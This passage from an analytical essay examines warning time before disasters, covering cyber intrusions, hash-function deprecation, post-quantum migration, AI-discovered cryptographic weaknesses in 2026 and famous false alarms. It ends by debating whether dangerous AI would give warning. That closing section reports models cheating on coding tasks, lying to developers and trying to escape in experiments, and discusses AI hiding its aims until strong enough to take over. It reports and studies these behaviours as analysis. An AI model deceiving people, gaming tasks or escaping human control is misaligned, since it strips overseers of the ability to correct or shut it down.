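The figures also leave out every intrusion that nobody has found. Intruders using one hidden program went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they investigate such an intrusion, they no longer have the record of how the intruder got in.

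Even a prompt alert may now leave no time to respond. Some gangs specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a more dangerous group. In 2022 the median time before this hand-off was more than eight hours, so a security team could leave a minor infection for a few hours. By 2025 the median had fallen to 22 seconds.

Time to exploit has fallen too. Mandiant's average was 63 days for 2018-19, 32 days for 2021-22 and five days for 2023. For 2025 it was about minus seven days, counting from the release of a patch, which is the software maker's repair. This does not mean that attackers usually have a week's start. If attackers exploit three flaws ten days after the patch and a fourth 58 days before it, the average is also minus seven:

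(10 + 10 + 10 − 58) ÷ 4 = −7

The average also covers only exploited flaws, and attackers never use most of the flaws that companies disclose. But the standard advice to install patches promptly depends on the patch coming before the attack, and for many of the most dangerous flaws it does not.

### The SolarWinds intrusion

The US Department of Homeland Security ran EINSTEIN, a system that monitored internet traffic entering and leaving civilian agencies and was supposed to give the government better warning of intrusions. In a 2010 summary of its cybersecurity plans, the White House said the next version would detect threats and respond to them automatically "before harm is done".

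EINSTEIN compared traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of previously seen attacks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in January 2016 that the system did not look for departures from an agency's normal traffic. The auditors also checked 489 known flaws in five common programs and found that the signatures covered only 29 of them, or about 6%.

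From March 2020, Russian intelligence officers got into American networks through Orion, a product made by the Texas company SolarWinds that organisations use to manage their computers. They had hidden code in Orion's official updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. They then picked out the victims they cared about, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

EINSTEIN raised no alarm. The updates came from a trusted supplier and carried its genuine digital signature. The hidden code contacted internet addresses that nobody had yet linked to an attack, so the traffic matched nothing on EINSTEIN's list.

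FireEye, a private company that then owned Mandiant, noticed the intrusion instead. It saw that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, and security staff asked the employee, who knew nothing about it. FireEye traced the intrusion to Orion and announced this on 13 December 2020, almost nine months after the first infected updates and about 15 months after the spies entered SolarWinds' network.

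Others had come close to discovering the campaign. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed odd traffic from a trial copy of Orion in late May 2020 and called in investigators. The investigators asked SolarWinds for help, but its engineers could not find a problem in their code. The security firm Volexity had also traced an intrusion at a think tank to an Orion server that summer, without discovering how the server had been compromised. Each group saw one odd case, and none recognised that it was part of a campaign.

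The outcome for the government as a whole was "no warning". EINSTEIN became useful once FireEye had published the details, because officials could search its records for other victims. A system that recognises known attacks can warn later victims, but only after someone else has discovered the attack.

In June 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs EINSTEIN, told Senator Ron Wyden that blocking Orion's outgoing internet connections would have neutralised the hidden code. This precaution would have worked without any warning of the attack. Some victims had taken it, and the spies got no further. CISA added that such blocking does not stop every kind of intrusion and may not be practical for every agency.

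### MD5 and SHA-1

Cryptography should be a much easier case. If any danger can be seen years ahead, the weakening of encryption should be, because researchers publish their attacks and can state how much computing each one needs, and anyone can track that figure as it falls.

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A digital signature is computed from this fingerprint, so it is secure only while nobody can make two files with the same fingerprint, known as a collision. Someone who can make a collision can take the signature from a harmless file and attach it to a harmful one.

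| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First serious weakness published | 1996 | February 2005 |
| First collision | August 2004 | February 2017 |
| Warning before the first collision | 8 years | 12 years |
| Microsoft stops trusting it for websites | February 2014 | May 2017 |

In 1996 the German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in MD5's central component. He had not broken MD5 itself, but he recommended that people stop using it where collisions mattered. SHA-1 was already available as a replacement, but many organisations kept using MD5. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues produced collisions in the full algorithm.

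MD5 remained in use even after that. Websites prove their identity with certificates signed by a few trusted companies, some of which were still signing with MD5 in 2008. That December, a group of researchers demonstrated the danger by using about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a credential that would have let them impersonate almost any secure website. The companies soon stopped using MD5. But in 2012 investigators found a spying program called Flame on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It had passed as a genuine Microsoft update because one of Microsoft's licensing systems still relied on MD5. This was 16 years after Dobbertin's warning and nearly eight after the first full collisions, so the outcome was clearly "warning unused".

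SHA-1's users did slightly better. In 2005 Wang and two other colleagues showed that finding a collision should take about 2^69 steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the 2^80 the design was meant to require. The attack still took too much computation for anyone to try. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets America's civilian cryptography standards, told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures after 2010, and later extended the deadline to the end of 2013.

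In 2012 the security writer Bruce Schneier published an estimate by Jesse Walker, an engineer at Intel, that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. Researchers from Google and a Dutch institute produced one in February 2017. They calculated that renting the computers for the main part of the work would have cost between $110,000 and $560,000, depending on the rate. Walker could forecast this well because the best attack was public and the price of computing was falling steadily.

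Google's Chrome browser had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, so after 12 years of warning its users were safe with about a month to spare. Other users of SHA-1 took longer to replace it. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, let a payments company obtain new SHA-1 certificates after the agreed cut-off because more than 10,000 of the company's card terminals could not use the replacement. NIST's final date for removing SHA-1 from federal systems is the end of 2030, almost 26 years after Wang's attack.

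Some of this delay was defensible. A website cannot drop an old standard until its visitors' devices support the new one. In December 2015 Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, estimated that 3-7% of browsers in use could not handle SHA-1's replacement, and he argued that a strict cut-off would shut tens of millions of people out of secure websites, mostly in poorer countries. This problem explains why the last few years of the transition were hard, but not why so little happened in the first few, when the replacement already existed and suppliers could have stopped selling new equipment that lacked it.

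### Mosca's inequality

A broken hash function lets somebody forge things from then on. Broken encryption is worse, because it also exposes the past. A spy can record encrypted messages today, store them and read them once a way to break the encryption exists. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the consequence into a simple inequality. Some data will be exposed if

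years of secrecy needed + migration time > years until the break

Suppose an organisation must keep its data secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption will take seven years, and the old method will be breakable in 12 years. Data encrypted with the old method just before the replacement is finished must stay secret until year 17, five years after that method becomes breakable.

The five years of exposure apply to messages encrypted with the old method at the end of the migration, in year 7. They need protection until year 17, but the old method fails in year 12. A message encrypted today is safe because it needs protection only until year 10. Any message encrypted with the old method after year 2 is exposed for some period, because it needs protection past year 12.

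So the organisation has two years to finish, although the break is 12 years away. In the terms used for other dangers, the lead time is two years, the response time is seven, and the margin is minus five. A manager who waits for signs that the break is close will start after the deadline.

The deadline for migration depends on what needs protecting. A one-time login code needs to stay secret for a minute, while medical records may need to stay secret for a lifetime. Secrecy does not matter for most signatures, and a forger can do nothing until the algorithm is broken, so migration only has to finish before then.

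### Quantum computers and the deadlines

Mosca had quantum computers in mind. In 1994 Peter Shor proved that a large enough one could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which now protect most internet connections. Nobody is known to have built such a machine, but estimates of how large it must be have fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common form of RSA would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In May 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to less than one million. Someone tracking only the machines in laboratories would have missed most of that change.

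In a 2024 survey for the Global Risk Institute, Mosca and Marco Piani asked 32 experts when a machine able to break RSA would arrive. On average, the experts put the chance of this happening within ten years at between 19% and 34%, depending on how one interprets their answers.

NIST published the first replacement standards, known as post-quantum cryptography, in August 2024. They rest on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), which gives civilian agencies until the end of 2030 to protect their most sensitive systems against eavesdropping, and another year to replace the digital signatures. Setting the earlier deadline for eavesdropping fits Mosca's reasoning, since recorded messages are already at risk and most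 signatures are not.

Other users have more time. NIST's final timetable, published on 27 October 2026, deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030, meaning that people may still use them at some risk (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). It forbids them only after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Google has set itself a target of 2029.

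Messages sent with the old encryption before these deadlines could still be exposed afterward. If an agency uses it on the last day of 2030 to send a message that must stay secret for ten years, the encryption has to remain unbroken until the end of 2040. If a company waits until the end of 2035 to switch, that date becomes the end of 2045. On the odds experts gave in 2024, there is a substantial chance under either deadline that some ten-year secrets will come out early. But the case of the SHA-1 card terminals suggests that an earlier deadline might have been impossible to meet.

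### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

These timetables assumed that the threat to current encryption would come from quantum computers, but during 2026 it became clear that AI might find another way to break it.

The first public sign came on 28 July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that one of the company's AI models had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. The model also found a better attack on a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Neither result affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was already choosing new standards and replacing old ones.

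Four months later, on 2 December, the NSA (America's codebreaking agency) and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

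People struggled to reconcile the two messages. Many also confused the discoveries with papers Anthropic had published on 30 November about possible weaknesses in the new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to those papers. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said they were unrelated. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned methods in current use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

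In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) added that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government. They did not disclose the methods or the dates of discovery. Both will finish their own migration in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

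*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several guesses about the discovery. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that it may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier heard much the same from a source he trusts. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. But according to a December 2026 summary by the news site Bloomingbit, the *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, the common form of RSA.

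### What the early disclosure bought

Anyone could follow SHA-1's decline for 12 years. These weaknesses, by contrast, "have always existed", as the companies put it, but until December only a small circle could have known that the methods were weaker than they looked. A chart of published attacks would have been reassuring right up to the announcement. In July, the public did get evidence that AI was becoming able to find such weaknesses. This indicated the kind of harm to expect, but not when it would happen or what it would affect.

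Defenders were lucky that a replacement was ready. Governments and companies had spent years preparing for quantum computers, and the new encryption standards also protect against these weaknesses. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already covers about 70% of British internet traffic. If AI had found the weaknesses in 2016, defenders would have had to wait for a replacement.

The disclosure gave organizations time to migrate, but how much depends on when somebody else finds the same weaknesses. Two companies found them independently within months, which suggests that a third could. The joint statement notes that American labs are not the only ones doing research. If a company finishes migrating in mid-2027 instead of at the end of 2029 as planned, it will stop sending vulnerable messages two and a half years earlier, but it cannot protect messages that a spy has already recorded.

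Secrecy also does harm, because an organisation that does not know which method is weak cannot tell which systems to replace first. Soghoian fears a panicked upgrade as large as the one for the millennium bug but without the years of planning. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The companies argue that details would help attackers, and that naming even one method would tell every codebreaking agency where to look. That seems a good reason to withhold the technique itself, but a weaker one to withhold the discovery dates, which outsiders need to judge how quickly the warning reached them.

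Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The agency employs many mathematicians and has an interest in reading other countries' messages. If it had found the weaknesses earlier and kept them secret, it had a warning that the public lacked. There is no public evidence either way, so the case has to be scored "unknown" for now.

NIST (2026) said on 3 December, 37 days after publishing its final timetable, that it urgently needed to re-examine its earlier projections. Soghoian reports that a faster timetable will follow soon. Britain has kept its date of 2030 for the most important systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the date was not optional. The two companies that know most about the weaknesses have chosen 2027. They may be more worried than the officials, or it may be easier for a company to change its own systems than for a government to change a whole country's.

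### Repairing software faster than attackers can use it

AI has also been finding many ordinary software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company held the model back from general release and gave it first to large software makers and other defenders, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. At the time of the announcement, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found.

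That head start lasts only as long as attackers lack comparable models. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its four closest intelligence allies warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August letter in which more than 100 companies spoke of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. In November NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Unlike the other two, that forecast has a date by which people can check it.

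The companies that signed the August letter also sell AI or security products, and Mandiant did not think AI had directly caused the breaches of 2025. Most still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. But heeding the warnings takes little extra work where they call for repairs that organisations should be making anyway.

Engineers normally test a patch before installing it on important systems, because a faulty one can shut them down. Skipping a week of testing fixes the flaw a week sooner but increases the risk of an outage. In November a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, among others. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no sign of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

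## False alarms and the cost of acting early

Acting on any warning has downsides, such as the outages that hurried software patches can cause. A government that tries to avoid surprises by responding to weaker signs will face those downsides more often.

### What a more sensitive alarm costs

A hit is an alarm followed by the harm, in contrast to a miss or a false alarm. Suppose a crisis occurs in 2% of years, and an alarm sounds in 90% of those years but also in 10% of quiet years. In 1,000 years there will be 20 crises, and the alarm will catch 18 of them. It will also sound in 98 of the 980 quiet years. The share of alarms followed by a crisis is therefore

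18 ÷ (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

The alarm is right in 90% of years, but about five in six of its warnings are false because quiet years are much more common than crisis years.

Suppose officials lower the threshold so that the alarm catches 95% of crises but sounds in 25% of quiet years. Or suppose they instead find better evidence that halves the original number of false alarms.

| Alarm, over 1,000 years | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Alarms followed by a crisis |
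|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 2 | 98 | 16% |
| Lower threshold | 19 | 1 | 245 | 7% |
| Better evidence | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |

Lowering the threshold catches one more crisis in 1,000 years and adds 147 false alarms. Only better evidence can reduce false alarms without causing more misses.

The original alarm would sound about once every nine years, and there is a 43% chance that its first five alarms would all be false. After four decades of false alarms, officials might reasonably conclude that it was broken, even though it was working as designed. If they then ignored half its alarms, it would protect them from only 45% of crises. False alarms have led people to discount later warnings. Before Pearl Harbor, earlier signs of an impending attack had lowered America's guard "like so many false alarms", according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. A mistaken forecast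 of war in May 1973 also made Israeli analysts more confident that there would be no war that October.

Yet it can still be right to act on a 16% chance. The test is whether

chance of the harm × loss the response would prevent > cost of the response

If 16% of alarms are correct, responding to an alarm is worthwhile when the response would prevent a loss more than about six times its cost. Suppose a government spends $1 billion after each of the 116 alarms, and each response to a real crisis saves $10 billion. It spends $116 billion and saves $180 billion, although 98 of its responses achieve nothing.

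Officials may prefer to wait until they are sure. Blum and Pate-Cornell (2015), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, describe an analyst who has seen some signs of an attack and can alert a decision-maker now or wait to learn more. Waiting should reduce false alarms, but it uses up lead time. Copple argues that the idea of an "unambiguous" warning gives policymakers a false sense of security. The economist Thomas Schelling, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), wrote that people tend to act only once they are certain the moment has come, "which is usually too late".

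### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested a missile able to reach the United States, and weeks later it launched Sputnik. By the end of that year the CIA was projecting 100 such missiles by 1960 and Air Force intelligence 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Soviets had deployed two by the end of 1960.

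The early projections gave the number of missiles the Soviets *could* deploy, but many people took them as forecasts of the number they would deploy. The Defense Department introduced a "probable" figure only in January 1960. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the supposed missile gap. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that officials had kept Kennedy in the dark. The Arms Control Association reports that Kennedy chose to believe the Air Force's numbers over what administration officials told him.

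The State Department's earlier *National Intelligence Estimate* had put the Soviet force at 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, new evidence cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented with an estimate of about 50, and Day puts the true number at four.

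The cost of the missile gap scare is hard to isolate. Kennedy had come to office promising to close the gap (Institute for Global Affairs, *Don't Mind the Missile Gap*, 2024), and in March 1961 he asked Congress to speed up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. But President Dwight Eisenhower had started both programmes, and Kennedy might have expanded them anyway. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) that American spending on strategic forces fell after 1961. That is good evidence against an endless spiral of spending, but it does not show how much less the country would have spent without the scare.

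The false alarm over the missile gap may also have caused later underestimates. Albert Wohlstetter checked 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that American defence secretaries made between 1962 and 1971. The middle of the predicted range was too low in nearly all of them and too high in only two. Not counting missiles already deployed or under construction, the Soviets added about three times as many intercontinental missiles as the mid-range forecasts implied. Many of the predictions covered the same build-up, so they amount to far fewer than 51 independent tests. Wohlstetter thought that public embarrassment over the missile gap had encouraged officials to swing to the opposite extreme.

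### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died. Scientists identified a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests showed that it had spread among more than 200 recruits. Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that experts believed a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. Some also thought that epidemics came every eleven years, which made the next one due in 1977.

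On 24 March 1976, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). But the virus did not return, and on 16 December officials stopped the vaccinations because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The CDC had received reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The disorder affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

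Governments spent roughly $125 million on the swine flu programme and probably another $100 million on the more than 4,100 lawsuits that followed. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review commissioned by the new health secretary, also describes a "progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities".

The gamble was still reasonable on money alone. The 1968 flu pandemic cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, spending $225 million was worthwhile at any chance of a pandemic above about 12%:

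225 ÷ 1,950 ≈ 0.12

But officials never gave Ford a probability to compare with such a figure. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg report that senior health officials were proud of refusing to put numbers on the risk. The experts called a pandemic a "strong possibility" of unknown probability, so no later evidence could clearly show that the risk had fallen.

Their main criticism is that officials combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to people. Manufacturers had to begin production almost at once, but officials did not have to decide in March to use the vaccine. The government could have stockpiled it and waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. If it had, it would have paid for unused vaccine but injured nobody.

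David Sencer, who ran the CDC, had rejected stockpiling because he feared the flu would spread faster than anyone could distribute the vaccine. In 1957 Americans had received only about a quarter of the available doses before massive outbreaks began. Some state officials later said they could have planned and finished vaccinating within two months of a second outbreak. That seems optimistic, since the programme, at its actual pace, would have needed about 44 weeks to reach 200 million people. A visible epidemic would have made people more eager to be vaccinated, but waiting for one could well have led to more deaths. Sencer and Millar, who both helped run the programme, still maintain it is better to overreact when lives are at stake, though they accept that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate.

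### Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003

American intelligence agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. In October 2002 they made the opposite mistake, stating in a national estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the nuclear claim. President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud.

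UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By early March 2003 they had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded the following year that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

By the American withdrawal in 2011, nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died in the war and the violence that followed. The Congressional Research Service put the direct cost to the United States at about $815 billion by 2014. The false alarm was not the only cause of the war, because Bush had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein, but the alleged weapons were the main public justification.

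Bush's argument resembles the case for acting on a 16% chance, but it compares war only with doing nothing. Inspections were a much less drastic response and were already producing evidence. A few more months of inspections would probably have made the weapons look less likely, while an invasion could not be undone. Officials had a better reason to hurry with swine flu, because the virus could have spread across the country in weeks.

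### How many alleged false alarms were false

These three cases are famous because the alarms were expensive and wrong, so they cannot show how often precautions prove unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner sought a broader count for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, collecting 88 cases that critics had called needless health or environmental regulation and checking each against later scientific evidence.

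| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 |
| The alarm was false | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner identify four false alarms: the 1976 swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, and a maize disease that American officials wrongly expected to ruin a second harvest. They conclude that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking justified precautions.

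The figure of 4 in 88 depends on a strict definition of a false alarm, which required that regulators had acted and that there was now high confidence that the risk did not exist. Of the 32 cases that the evidence had settled, four were false alarms, or about 13%. If all the undecided risks also turned out to be harmless, the share would be 36 of 64, or 56%. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the method uses questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. For example, the review lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American food regulators consider it safe.

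The rules also leave out harm that false alarms cause without leading to regulation. Hansen and Tickner exclude the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because no government restricted the vaccine, although many British parents refused it for their children. The review shows that critics often call an alarm false before the evidence supports that judgment. It cannot give a general rate of false alarms, because it began with a list of complaints rather than all the warnings that regulators had acted on.

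### The millennium bug

The millennium bug is the hardest case to judge, since the warning may have seemed false only because people acted on it. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. Engineers had known about this for decades, and nobody could dispute the deadline.

The research firm Gartner estimated that repairing the Year 2000 bug would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion. When 2000 began, power stations kept running and aircraft kept flying, but some systems failed. The Pentagon couldn't process images from some spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them an incorrect estimate of their risk of having a baby with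 Down's syndrome, a fault that staff did not discover until May.

Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less than the United States or Britain on preparing for the Y2K bug and suffered little more. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Many small businesses did this without serious trouble.

Defenders of the spending reply that Russia depended less on computers, and that countries that started late could use software American companies had already repaired. These are good explanations for some of the difference, but they are also reasons to think later and cheaper repairs could work. They are less convincing for Italy, a rich country with plenty of computers.

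Engineers found and fixed date errors in important systems before the deadline, so the danger was real, and the outcome for those systems was "warned in time". Whether all the spending was necessary is "unknown". A better test would have compared similar organisations in the same country that had and had not made repairs, but nobody planned one in advance. Fixing a payroll program after it fails is also much safer than fixing a reactor's controls after they fail, so the experience of small businesses is weak evidence about the most dangerous systems.

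### Are surprises inevitable?

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known explanation of why warnings fail. She separated signals, which point to the coming attack, from noise, which is irrelevant or misleading. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) quotes her conclusion that the United States missed the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant" material, not a lack of relevant material. Other reports had pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and the true signals became obvious only afterwards.

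Her account only partly fits the missile gap. Khrushchev's boasts were noise, and they did mislead people. But according to a CIA (1975) history, the heart of the dispute was "an information gap of major proportions", which spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed in late 1961. Analysts had too few signals, so collecting more information solved the problem, whereas at Pearl Harbor it might only have added to the noise.

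The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is usually ambiguous, leaders often disregard good analysis, and reforms tend to replace one error with another. If analysts always assume the worst, for example, responding to their warnings becomes expensive and leaders stop listening.

Iraq supports the point about reforms. After missing Iraq's weapons programme before 1991, analysts became too ready to believe in a later one that did not exist. But that failure was not inevitable, since the State Department's intelligence bureau had judged the nuclear evidence more accurately and inspectors were in the country. Betts's claim is more persuasive about a long series of judgments than about any single one.

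Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, argued in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that warnings prevent attacks when they are specific and leaders are receptive. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, codebreakers told Admiral Chester Nimitz where the Japanese fleet would strike and roughly when. He believed them and had his aircraft carriers waiting. Dahl found the same pattern in terrorist plots that authorities stopped. Broad warnings that an enemy was dangerous rarely helped, because no one could tell from them what to do.

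In 1976 Ford was as receptive as Nimitz, approving the vaccination plan eleven days after it reached his health secretary. The warning was specific about the virus and the season in which it might return, but turned out to be wrong. Dahl's conditions explain when leaders can use a true warning, but leaders have to decide before they know whether a warning is true. More receptive leaders will therefore also act on more false alarms, unless they demand more specific evidence before taking the steps that could do harm. Neustadt and Fineberg's trigger would have required such evidence by delaying vaccination until a second outbreak showed that the virus was spreading.

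## The argument that dangerous AI will give warning

Nobody can yet test the claim that there will be warning before an AI catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened. For now, people can only judge the claim by the arguments for each premise. Warning time here means the time between the first reliable sign that AI is close to a dangerous ability and the harm itself. The harm could come from misuse, such as a criminal using an AI model to attack a power grid, or from a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against them. The worst fears concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything.

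### Three reasons to expect a warning

Some researchers expect a warning because they expect gradual progress. Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He concluded that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first, and that this version will already change the world a great deal. On this view, weaker systems will fail visibly while people can still learn from the failures. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly assumes "approximate continuity", which would let developers test their safeguards step by step as models improve.

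AI companies also rely on capability evaluations to find dangerous abilities before releasing a model. In 2023 Paul Christiano, the researcher who made the case for gradual progress, was leading a push for companies to adopt "responsible scaling policies", according to Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. A company with such a policy decides in advance which test results will require stronger safeguards and promises not to go further without them.

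In an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will have decades to adapt to AI. They call it a "normal technology" like electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. They think the risks of AI come mainly from its use, so a sudden advance in a laboratory would not cause a sudden disaster. They exclude military AI from this argument.

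These arguments support different premises. Gradual progress would leave traces, evaluations would help people find and interpret them, and slow adoption would leave time to respond. None of them shows that people would act on a warning.

### The case against relying on one

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that advanced AI would have no fire alarm. He and Nate Soares returned to the subject in 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, where they consider whether a smaller disaster might alert people to a larger danger. Their answer is "maybe", but they expect no sign so clear that everyone accepts it. They think people will get used to AI systems trying to escape human control, because each attempt will be only slightly more capable than the last, and that such attempts will be "an old story" by the time one succeeds.

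*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, focuses more on speed. It estimates that the research effort AI can supply is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI becomes as good as human researchers, the world could see a century of technological progress in a decade.

Forethought illustrates this by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In that timeline, about 200 days separate the discovery of fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course with only a day to decide. People and parliaments would not speed up with the research, so it would be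 as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

### Are there traces before the danger?

People might notice that a system is unsafe while it is still doing unimportant work. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

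The argument that dangerous AI will give warning works for a clumsy system but not for one that behaves well until it has enough power to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares add that harm may not grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be nothing alarming to see while the system is still weak.

But a system that wanted power might lose its chance if it waited. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* suggests that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects more powerful AIs to come later. A failed attempt would be a very clear warning. However, the commenter describes this only as a possibility, and a government could hardly plan on it.

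AI models have already shown milder signs of dangerous behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, and Yudkowsky and Soares list models that cheated on coding problems, lied to their developers or tried to escape in laboratory experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem that developers can work on, while Yudkowsky and Soares think this behaviour should already have been enough to cause alarm.

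It is less certain that each dangerous ability will leave its own trace, because testers can look only for abilities they have thought of. After the news in December 2026 that AI had found weaknesses in widely used encryption, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance". Anthropic's results in July had hinted at that discovery, but a dangerous ability in a field that nobody was testing might appear without any hint.

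### Can anyone see inside the companies?

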